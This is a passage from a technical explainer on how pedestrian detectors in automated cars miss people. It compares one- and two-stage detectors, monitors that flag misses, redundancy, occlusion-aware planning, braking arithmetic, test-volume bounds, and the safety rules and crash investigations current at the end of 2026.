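They didn't test this by removing the alignment. If alignment were the main reason, Cascade R-CNN should consistently lead on small and heavily hidden people. The table shows their MR^-2 results, in per cent, for detectors tested on a dataset they were not trained on. It leaves out tests on EuroCity Persons, where CSP's fixed box proportions probably put it at a disadvantage.

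| Training → test | Small: Cascade R-CNN | Small: CSP | Heavy: Cascade R-CNN | Heavy: CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons → Caltech | 9.8 | 13.3 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| EuroCity Persons → Caltech | 9.6 | 13.7 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| CrowdHuman → Caltech | 11.2 | 5.7 | 32.3 | 31.9 |
| Wider Pedestrian → Caltech | 10.8 | 3.0 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| EuroCity Persons → CityPersons | 11.4 | 16.6 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| CrowdHuman → CityPersons | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.8 | 44.8 |
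| Wider Pedestrian → CityPersons | 21.6 | 22.4 | 57.4 | 58.2 |

CSP has the lower miss rate in three of the seven tests on small people and four of the seven on heavily hidden people. Its best results come after training on CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian, so which design does better depends partly on the training data. Cascade R-CNN also refines its boxes through a series of classifiers, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this refinement from that of alignment.

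A second stage might also help in dark areas, where any one point on a person may provide only weak evidence. A classifier that receives features from the whole region could combine that evidence. But one-stage detectors also use a wide patch of the image at each location, and they may combine the evidence just as well. Without a count of misses, the 2020 claim about vehicles in darker areas doesn't show which type of detector works better there.

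### Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on EuroCity Persons

Hasan and colleagues list miss rates on EuroCity Persons for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and YOLOv3, a one-stage detector. On the Reasonable subset, the miss rate is 7.3% for Faster R-CNN and 8.5% for YOLOv3. For people who are 40% to 80% hidden, it is 52.0% for Faster R-CNN and 37.0% for YOLOv3. These results might suggest that two-stage detectors are better at finding visible people and one-stage detectors are better at finding hidden ones.

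The figures come from Braun and colleagues, whose training settings explain most of the difference. This version of Faster R-CNN was trained only on people who were at most 40% hidden, while YOLOv3 was trained on people up to 80% hidden. The team also enlarged the images by 30% for Faster R-CNN, but not for YOLOv3, because training would have needed too much memory. Other versions of Faster R-CNN in the same study allow a closer comparison. The table shows MR^-2 in per cent for the dataset's own subsets.

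| Detector | Most hidden people in training | Images enlarged | Reasonable | Small | Occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | yes | 7.3 | 16.6 | 52.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80% | yes | 8.1 | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | no | 9.4 | 22.8 | 55.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80% | no | 9.4 | 23.4 | 35.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 80% | no | 8.5 | 17.8 | 37.0 |
| SSD | 80% | no | 10.5 | 20.5 | 42.0 |
| R-FCN with hard example mining | 80% | yes | 12.1 | 19.6 | 44.0 |

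With the same limit on hidden people and the same image size, the detectors' apparent strengths are reversed. YOLOv3 has a lower miss rate on Reasonable (8.5% against 9.4%), and Faster R-CNN has a slightly lower one on Occluded (35.4% against 37.0%). Enlarging the images puts Faster R-CNN ahead on all three subsets. At the original image size, changing the limit on hidden people lowers Faster R-CNN's Occluded miss rate by about 20 points, far more than its 1.6-point lead over YOLOv3 on that subset.

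Even the closer comparison isn't fully controlled, because Faster R-CNN used a VGG-16 backbone and YOLOv3 used Darknet-53. R-FCN shares Faster R-CNN's backbone and also has two stages, but it did worse than both one-stage detectors on Reasonable and Occluded. So two detectors with the same number of stages can differ more than Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 do.

Faster R-CNN was also slower than YOLOv3. On the same computer, it processed 1.7 of the original images a second, compared with 3.8 for YOLOv3. Enlarging an image by 30% in each direction gives it 69% more pixels, which slows Faster R-CNN further. A developer with a fixed time limit might do better with a one-stage detector and larger images.

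### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of the 2020 claim would change the number of stages and keep everything else the same. It would also have to measure unusual clothing directly. Researchers could run it in five steps:

1. Train a one-stage and a two-stage detector with the same pretrained backbone, images, image size, labels and rules for ignoring people.
2. Train each design once with focal loss and once with random sampling, to separate the effect of the stages from that of the training rule.
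3. Photograph the same people in the same places in ordinary and unusual clothes, by day and at night.
4. Use a separate set of ordinary images to set each detector's threshold so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms, for example 0.1 per image.
5. Count the misses for each outfit and compare how much they increase.

The fourth step matters because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different detectors.

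The fifth step separates a better detector from one that copes better with new clothes. These results are invented:

| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in unusual clothes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Two-stage | 9% | 27% | 18 points |

The two-stage detector misses fewer people in both ordinary and unusual clothes, but unusual clothes reduce both detectors' performance equally. A test with only unusually dressed people would make it look as if the second stage helped specifically with unusual clothes.

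The test also needs enough people. Suppose 400 people wear unusual clothes, and 25 of them are missed only by the one-stage detector and 15 only by the two-stage detector. The difference is 10 people, or 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(25 + 15) = 6.3 people, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,600 people and the same proportions, the difference would be 40 people and the standard error about 12.6, which would be much harder to explain by chance. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether the result depends on one lucky training run.

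### Newer detectors

Recent comparisons don't consistently favour either design. In the occlusion tests described earlier, Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people than YOLOv12-S, but the researchers didn't count false alarms. In *DensePed-Lite*'s comparison on CityPersons, YOLOv11s had slightly higher recall than Faster R-CNN. In both comparisons, the detectors differed in much more than the number of stages.

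The distinction between one-stage and two-stage detectors has also become less clear. Many detectors in the DETR family revise each query's box over several layers, using image features from around the current box. This resembles a second stage, although the detector doesn't cut out a region and pass it to a separate classifier. Some versions also choose their starting boxes in a first pass over the image, much as a region proposal network does.

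Pretraining often makes a larger difference than whether a detector has one stage or two. In the fog, rain and night tests described earlier, Faster R-CNN had both the lowest score, with an older convolutional backbone, and the highest, with a large pretrained one.

Open-vocabulary detection shows a similar pattern for new categories. Gu and colleagues' two-stage detector, ViLD, compares each region's features with a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a category's name. With embeddings learned from text alone, its AP on the 337 rare categories was 3.0. Using embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, raised this to 10.1. Also training the detector to match CLIP's image features raised it to 16.1. All three versions had two stages, so the improvement came from what CLIP had learned about pictures and words.

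## Can a system notice that it has missed someone?

A system can sometimes detect that it has probably missed someone, but the monitors tested so far fail to flag many misses or raise many false alarms. Other sensors and viewpoints can reveal some of the people a detector misses, and a car can slow down where someone might be hidden.

A system has difficulty noticing a missed person because the detector outputs no box for them. The car can be cautious about a reported pedestrian with a score of 0.55, but it has no such score for a pedestrian the detector missed. Sometimes the network has placed a weak candidate box on the person, like the 0.41 for the man behind the van, but patches of background can get similar scores. In other cases there is no candidate at all.

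### Rating boxes, rating images and finding the gap

A monitor is a program that runs beside the detector and estimates when the detector is wrong. Many monitors rate the boxes in the detector's output, which can expose a false alarm but not a missed person. Others rate the whole image and warn when the detector has probably missed something, without showing where. A few try to locate the missed object.

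Even a monitor that judges the whole image can fail if it relies on the detector's confidence scores. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested several monitors for a LiDAR detector on recorded drives. The monitors had to flag frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen frame with a miss a higher alarm score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. A monitor that raised the alarm when the detector's highest confidence score was low had an AUC of 0.436, worse than chance. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to give at least one of them a very high score.

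TRIM instead uses statistics of the detector's internal features over four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. Its AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. When Yatbaz and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without one. The test contained 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so this setting gives about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a frame contains a miss only from 15% to 18%.

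Monitors for camera detectors have done better in some tests. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined features from several layers of a detector's backbone. The AUC was 0.91 for DETR on KITTI but only 0.72 for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the monitor failed to flag 21% of the images with misses in the first case and 3% in the second. The low figure for BDD100K came with many false alarms, which the published scores imply were about three in ten of all alarms in that test.

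In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to locate the objects a given detector misses, using examples of its past misses. They used examples because simple rules would not cover all the misses. For two detectors, more than 28% of the misses matched none of the usual factors, such as occlusion or small size. On KITTI, the network found 88% of the missed objects, and 82% of its predictions were correct. It needs only the camera image, so a developer can use it with a detector whose inner workings are secret. But it is in effect a second detector, so it can also miss people without giving any sign that it has done so.

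### Comparing the detector with a larger model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a whole-image monitor around DINO, a large pretrained vision model and a predecessor of DINOv2. The detector was YOLOv8. Small trained networks convert YOLOv8's internal features into one list of 64 numbers and DINO's description of the image into another. The monitor then calculates how similar the two lists, a and b, are:

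similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The monitor accepts an image as safe if the similarity is high enough.

To train it, Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on COCO photographs of people. They labelled an image safe if YOLOv8 found every annotated person and unsafe if it missed at least one. Training then raised the similarity for safe images and lowered it for unsafe ones. An image got the same unsafe label whether YOLOv8 missed one person in a crowd of twenty or the only person in the image.

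The team set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of safe images in a validation set, then tested the monitor on 2,693 other COCO images. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. When general methods for recognising unfamiliar images were used instead, YOLOv8 found only about 65%, so it evidently misses many people in photographs that look ordinary.

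Zimmermann and colleagues then used the same threshold on six kinds of image from COCO-O. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found.

| Images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 |

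*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* reports 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images in its conclusion, but the average over the six kinds of unfamiliar images is only 34.2%. The monitor was supposed to reject unfamiliar images by default, because two unrelated lists of 64 numbers almost never reach the required similarity of 0.843. It must have accepted too many of the tattoo images, since YOLOv8 missed 88% of the people in those it accepted. In bad weather, which matters more for driving, YOLOv8 still missed 29% of the people in accepted images.

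In a car, an alarm from such a monitor wouldn't show where the missed person is. The car also couldn't set a bad image aside and wait for a better one, so it would have to slow down or ask the driver to take over. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes a lot of computing time.

### Two distances that disagree

A car can also check whether someone it has detected is partly hidden. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. One comes from the height of the box:

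distance = f × S / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is an assumed body height of 1.83 metres, and h is the height of the box in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a box 66 pixels tall means the person is about 20 metres away. The estimate hardly changes if a car hides the person's legs, as long as the detector still draws a box around the whole body.

The other estimate is the smallest distance inside the box, taken from a network that predicts the distance of every pixel. For an unobstructed person, that is roughly the person's distance, but for someone behind a parked car, it is the car's distance. In one KITTI image, a partly hidden pedestrian was 20.8 metres away according to the box height and 13.6 according to the depth network. For an unobstructed pedestrian in the same image, the estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres.

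To rank people by how likely they are to be hidden, the method needs only

score = smallest distance in the box × height of the box

An unobstructed person 20 metres away whose box is 66 pixels tall scores 1,320. At 40 metres the box is half as tall, so the score is the same. If the person at 20 metres stands behind a car at 13 metres, the score drops to 858. The focal length and body height affect every score equally, so they don't change the ranking.

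On KITTI, the AUC was 0.826 for distinguishing people with any occlusion from fully visible ones, and 0.909 for heavily occluded people. The method needed no training and no occlusion labels. But these results cover only people whom YOLOv8x had already detected. When Onyenweaku and colleagues used the annotators' boxes for all 709 labelled pedestrians, the AUC for heavy occlusion was 0.888. The depth cue is therefore present for missed people too, but a car on the road has no annotated boxes in which to measure it.

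A car's software could still use the score to assign more uncertainty to a detected person's position. The score depends heavily on the depth network, which took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor. In a recording from a low-mounted robot camera, the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. Onyenweaku and colleagues haven't tested it at night, in rain or in dense crowds.

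### Earlier frames and other cameras

If the detector found a car a moment ago, a tracker can estimate where it should be now. A missing box there suggests a miss, although the tracker may have drifted. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used clues such as the box's size, position and overlap with other boxes to train a classifier to distinguish the two cases. They also compared the boxes in the two images from a stereo camera, shifting each box from the right image to the matching place in the left one.

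With three detectors on KITTI, 65% to 87% of the misses that tracking flagged were real. The classifier reached an AP of 0.87 to 0.94 at picking them out. With stereo images, its AP was 0.77 to 0.88. These scores cover only suspected misses, and tracking can't flag a car that the detector never finds. In an example from Ramanagopal and colleagues, the detector first finds a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway, when a collision may already have happened.

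A camera somewhere else may have a clear view of someone hidden from the car. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea with photographs of ten cars taken from several angles, masking 30% or 50% of each image. They ran the detector on each view separately, then merged overlapping boxes. Adding a view with 30% masked raised the AP for a view with 50% masked from 0.28 to 0.55. When both views had 50% masked, combining them raised the AP by only 0.05 for one view and 0.10 for the other.

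The merged score can be lower than the better view's score. In one example, scores of 0.09 and 0.36 became 0.15, so a strict threshold could remove a car that was fairly clear in one view. The software also merges boxes only if they overlap in the image, which works for cameras with similar views. A roadside camera facing the other way would have to convert its detections to positions on a shared map. Both clocks would also have to agree, because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

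### Obstacles without a name

A car can avoid a pedestrian without recognising them as a person. Software can fit a surface to the LiDAR points on the road, group the remaining points into clusters and treat any large cluster in the car's path as an obstacle. Because this software doesn't classify objects, a silver rain cape can't make it misclassify the person wearing it. This makes such a system useful as a backup, and *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses collision avoidance when ordinary obstacle detection fails.

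Suppose a LiDAR's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 30 metres, the points are about 10 centimetres apart horizontally and 21 vertically, so a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 40 points. At 60 metres, the same person returns only about 10, which are harder to separate from noise. Radar can also detect an obstacle without identifying it, but a metal cover in the road may reflect strongly too and be mistaken for an obstacle.

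If the system detects an obstacle without classifying it, the car may brake for a drifting plastic bag. It also can't tell whether a narrow obstacle on the pavement is a post or a person who may step into the road. LiDAR has another limit, which is that a parked van blocks it as completely as it blocks a camera.

### When both detectors miss the same person

Adding a second detector helps most if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If each misses 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If every miss has a cause that affects both detectors, such as clothing absent from both training sets, the second detector doesn't help, because both miss the same 5%.

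Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, describe the relationship with the correlation ρ between the two systems' errors. For two detectors with the same miss rate p,

joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate for p = 5% |
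|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher values in small networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. With the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74, whether or not the networks had the same design. With separate training images, different designs and different starting weights, it was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Separate training data therefore reduced the correlation more than a different design did, but the errors were still far from independent. Classifying a letter is much simpler than finding a pedestrian, so the exact values may not apply to detectors in cars.

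Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in real detectors using images from a driving simulator. They report the share of objects on which both detectors were wrong and the share on which at least one was. The two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' error rates, from which we can calculate the highest rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

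| Pair | Both wrong | Highest expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Two versions of YOLO shared about twice as many errors as the other two pairs of detectors, but in all three pairs, both detectors failed together more often than chance would explain. The errors include false alarms, so these figures don't measure how often both detectors missed the same object.

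If the car accepts an object that either detector reports, it also accepts the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms, but the car then misses any object that either detector misses. Different sensors should share fewer causes of failure than two camera networks, but developers would have to measure this. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation between failures takes about as much test data as demonstrating the safety of the whole system directly.

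### Slowing down for someone who may be there

No detector or sensor on the car can find a child who is completely hidden behind a van. But the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, can still account for the possibility that a child might be there. It marks the areas the sensors can't cover, assumes a person could come out of them at up to some maximum speed, and chooses a path and speed that would leave room to react.

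*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) describes a simulated test in which a pedestrian walks out from between two parked cars. A planner that accounted for hidden areas had already reduced the car's speed by 65% when the car detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away. With a planner that ignored hidden areas, the car had to swerve and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 metres.

The test was fairly easy for the planner because the simulated pedestrian walked at exactly 0.84 metres per second, the highest speed the planner assumed for hidden pedestrians. A child running at 3 metres per second moves more than three times as fast. The planner was also given the places where pedestrians could appear, which it would have to work out for itself on a real street. This kind of planning also doesn't protect a person in full view whom the detector misses, because the planner treats that part of the road as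 visible and empty.

Driving this way takes longer. A car travelling at 30 km/h that slowed by 65% beside parked cars would take 6.9 seconds to cover 20 metres instead of 2.4. Over a kilometre of continuous parked cars, the same reduction would add almost four minutes. The planner in *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) compares possible paths on four quantities, including travel time, so its developers have to decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

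## What do these misses mean for road safety?

A missed pedestrian is hit only if the miss lasts until the car can no longer avoid them and nobody else prevents the collision. With ordinary automatic emergency braking, the driver can also brake, so a system that misses some people can still prevent many crashes. An automated car without an attentive driver lacks that backup. Official tests cover only a few of the conditions that cause misses, and proving that misses are very rare would take far more test runs than anyone makes on a track.

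### From a late detection to a collision

Suppose a child steps out 13.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). If the car brakes at once, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, it needs

stopping distance = v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres

and stops 1.8 metres short of the child. If detection takes 0.25 seconds longer, the car first travels another 3.5 metres at full speed, which leaves 10.4 metres for braking:

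impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 10.4) ≈ 5.1 m/s, or about 18 km/h

| Extra delay | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.9 m | stops 1.8 m short |
| 0.1 s | 12.5 m | stops 0.5 m short |
| 0.25 s | 10.4 m | hits at 18 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 7.0 m | hits at 33 km/h |
| 1 s | 0 m | hits at 50 km/h |

The car has about 0.13 seconds to spare, which is four frames from a camera that records 30 a second.

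The example leaves out several things that make a real stop harder. Brakes take time to reach full force, a wet road allows less braking, and the software usually needs several frames to confirm a detection. Feifel and colleagues allow 0.4 seconds for processing in their braking calculation. With that delay, the car in the example would hit the child at about 28 km/h even if the detector made no mistake. From 40 km/h, it would stop in time. The example also assumes the child stays in the car's path and neither the driver nor the car steers away.

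### Misses that last

The chance that a detector misses a pedestrian in several frames in a row depends on what causes the misses. With a miss rate of 20% per frame, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the misses are independent. If the pedestrian's clothing causes them all, the chance is close to 20%, because the clothing stays the same from frame to frame.

Even a small share of persistent misses makes several misses in a row much more likely. Suppose 1% of pedestrians wear something the detector never recognises, and its other misses are independent from frame to frame. The miss rate per frame can still be 20%, but the chance of five misses in a row is now about 1%, roughly thirty times what it would be if all misses were independent. The two cars that never slowed for reflective strips in the IIHS tests behaved more like they had persistent misses than random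 ones.

### Scoring the misses that matter most

MR^-2 gives a missed person on a distant pavement the same weight as one in front of the bumper. Feifel and colleagues propose to separate the two. Their proposal appeared online in 2025 but carries a 2022 copyright date, and the detectors in it are of that age. Using the pixel labels mentioned earlier, it sorts the people in CityPersons as follows:

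1. A person is possibly hidden if their own pixels fill less than 60% of their full box.
2. If objects such as cars, signs or plants fill more than 70% of the box, the person is hidden by the environment.
3. To find people hidden by a crowd, the method compares the person's own pixels with all the pixels in the box that show people.
4. People hidden in both ways form an ambiguous group, with looser limits.
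5. Everyone else is clearly visible, and belongs to the foreground if at least 190 pixels tall and to the background if not.

The 190-pixel figure is based on the distance needed for an emergency stop at 30 km/h on a slippery road. The car travels 4 metres during processing and 12 metres while braking. A safety margin adds 2 metres, and the length from the rear axle to the front of the car adds 4, for a total of 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in these images.

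The proposal also divides false alarms into three kinds. A scale error is a box centred on a real person but the wrong size, a localisation error is a box near a person but badly placed, and a ghost detection is a box unrelated to any person. Feifel and colleagues argue that ghosts disrupt an automated car most, since braking near a real pedestrian is less of a mistake than braking for nothing. They calculate their score like MR^-2, but include only foreground people and set the nine thresholds by ghosts per image rather than all false alarms per image.

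The team trained four detector designs 11 times each, with different random starting weights. The table shows the average scores in per cent, and lower is better.

| Feature extractor | MR^-2, Reasonable | Foreground, all false alarms | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

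BGC-HRNet is best on every score, but the order of the other detectors changes. FPN-ResNet-50 is last on the usual score, MR^-2 on the Reasonable subset, but second on both foreground scores. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second on the usual score to last on the ghost score. FPN-ResNet-50 and BGC-HRNet are 2.5 points apart on Reasonable, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap on the ghost score, so the data can't show that either is better at avoiding ghosts. Small, distant people make up most of the Reasonable subset, so a developer who picks a detector by MR^-2 is mostly choosing the one that is best at finding them.

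The foreground score leaves out some people who are at risk. At 50 km/h the same formula gives a stopping distance of 45 metres, so a person 30 metres away would count as background even though the car could not stop in time. The score also excludes everyone who is substantially hidden, even a child half behind a parked car ten metres ahead.

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold to find every foreground pedestrian also produces more ghosts. In 7 of the 44 training runs, the detector still missed someone in the foreground with the threshold as low as 0.01. Every detector produced at least 0.48 ghosts per image at its best foreground miss rate, or about one false person in every two images.

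### How much testing would show that misses are rare?

Most of the detectors in that study could find all 348 foreground pedestrians at some threshold. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would still have about a one-in-six chance of doing the same, so this result doesn't prove that the detectors are safe.

If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is close to

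upper bound ≈ 3 / n

| Encounters without a miss | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 348 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for only five encounters. AAA made five runs for each outfit and time of day, so even a car that avoided every collision in a set could, on that evidence alone, fail nearly half the time.

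To show that a detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians or vehicles, testers need about 30,000 encounters with no misses. If the detector misses one, they need about 47,000 in total. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian count as one encounter.

Each condition also needs its own test. If 1% of the people in 30,000 successful encounters wore reflective workwear, the test includes only 300 of them, and the miss rate for workwear could still be 1%. Four outfits, three levels of light and three degrees of occlusion make 36 combinations, and testing them all at 30,000 encounters each would take more than a million encounters. Developers can reduce that number if they have good reason to believe that two conditions cause the same kinds of miss, but the clothing tests show that such assumptions can be unsafe. Earlier results may also not hold after a major software update,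 since a retrained network may miss people whom the old one detected.

### What the rules require at the end of 2026

In the European Union, every newly registered car and van has needed automatic emergency braking that reacts to pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026. New vehicle types have needed it since July 2024, according to *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) by UDV, the accident research department of the German insurers' association. Older cars without it may stay on the road. The approval test, in UN Regulation No. 152, uses a dummy that crosses in daylight of at least 2,000 lux, so it doesn't cover darkness or unusual clothing. UDV recommends that lawmakers add tests in lower light, during turns and at higher speeds.

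Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, goes further than the law, though no manufacturer has to earn a good rating. UDV describes how its pedestrian tests have grown:

- In 2016, an adult crossed from either side and a child ran out between parked cars.
- In 2018, Euro NCAP added a pedestrian walking ahead of the car in the same direction, and ran its first tests in the dark.
- In 2020, it added cars that turn or reverse towards a pedestrian.
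- In 2023, the child also ran out between parked cars in the dark.

The 2026 protocols were due to add pedestrians who cross as a stopped car pulls away. These scenarios vary lighting, movement and obstruction, but UDV doesn't mention any change of clothing in its account. UDV also wants Euro NCAP to test in rain, fog, glare and the harsh contrast of sun and shadow.

The United States has a stricter standard, but carmakers do not have to meet it yet. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must not touch the dummy in track tests (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The standard covers pedestrians in daylight and in darkness (Harris,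 Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

One test hides a pedestrian dummy behind two parked dummy cars, one metre apart. The pedestrian crosses one metre beyond the farther car, and the sides of the parked cars are at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path. At 5 km/h, the pedestrian would come into view about 1.6 seconds before reaching the middle of the path. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time, which leaves more room than the child in the braking example had. The test covers a person who is hidden and then suddenly in full view, but not one whose legs stay hidden behind a bonnet, a case in which detectors do much worse. The standard also doesn't require a range of outfits.

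NHTSA also requires the car to tell the driver when the system malfunctions or a blocked sensor reduces its performance. If the sensors are clean and working but the system fails to recognise a person in a cape, that does not count as a malfunction, so the car does not have to tell the driver about the failure.

Carmakers asked NHTSA for some tolerance in the test, such as letting a car pass if it succeeds in five runs out of seven, or letting it touch the dummy at up to 10 km/h. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 97% of the time. NHTSA refused both requests. It estimated that even collisions at up to 8 km/h are fatal in about 0.4% of cases and cause serious injury in another 0.7%.

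Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to meet the automatic emergency braking standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with a 60-day comment period. Although its announcement is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the text describes a proposed rule, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. The carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard, and Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the court had put the case on hold.

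NHTSA has become less optimistic about the technology. In 2024 it defended the deadline by citing a tested car that had met the requirements and cost less than the market average. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. In 2026 NHTSA said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light, but the announcement gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how often the cars hit a pedestrian dummy.

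In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that manufacturers could be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore to sell them. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. If the systems fail mainly in low light, the delay mostly postpones protection for people who walk at night.

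Two international standards address this problem for developers. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and an error-free program still fail to recognise someone. Developers following it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to machine learning, including how training data is chosen and checked. Neither standard lists particular clothes, light levels or degrees of occlusion that a car must handle, so a developer could follow the process carefully and still overlook a case such as reflective trousers.

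### What crash investigators found

The best-known death involving an automated car occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

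Uber's software then used up the remaining time by waiting one second before braking hard, a delay meant to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. A detector that recognised a person with a bicycle might have prevented the death, as might a tracker that kept the pedestrian's path when her label changed.

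In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the software recognises such conditions and responds to them properly. The inquiry therefore covers both detectors that miss objects in glare and cars that fail to slow down or hand over control when they should, but opening it did not establish that either failure had occurred.

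In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit them. If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly past double-parked vehicles near a school.

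UDV looked for three types of reasons why ordinary cars with AEB still had crashes that the system should have covered. The situation may have exceeded the system's limits, for instance because the car was going too fast. The driver may have overridden the system by steering or pressing the accelerator by mistake. Or the system may have failed to react. Only some of these failures to react would be detector misses, and accident records rarely contain the camera images needed to identify them.

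### What emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does prevent crashes with pedestrians. The strongest evidence is Cicchino's comparison of American cars with and without AEB, which found that cars with it had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall. The German data also suggest a benefit but contain too few pedestrian cases to add much evidence.

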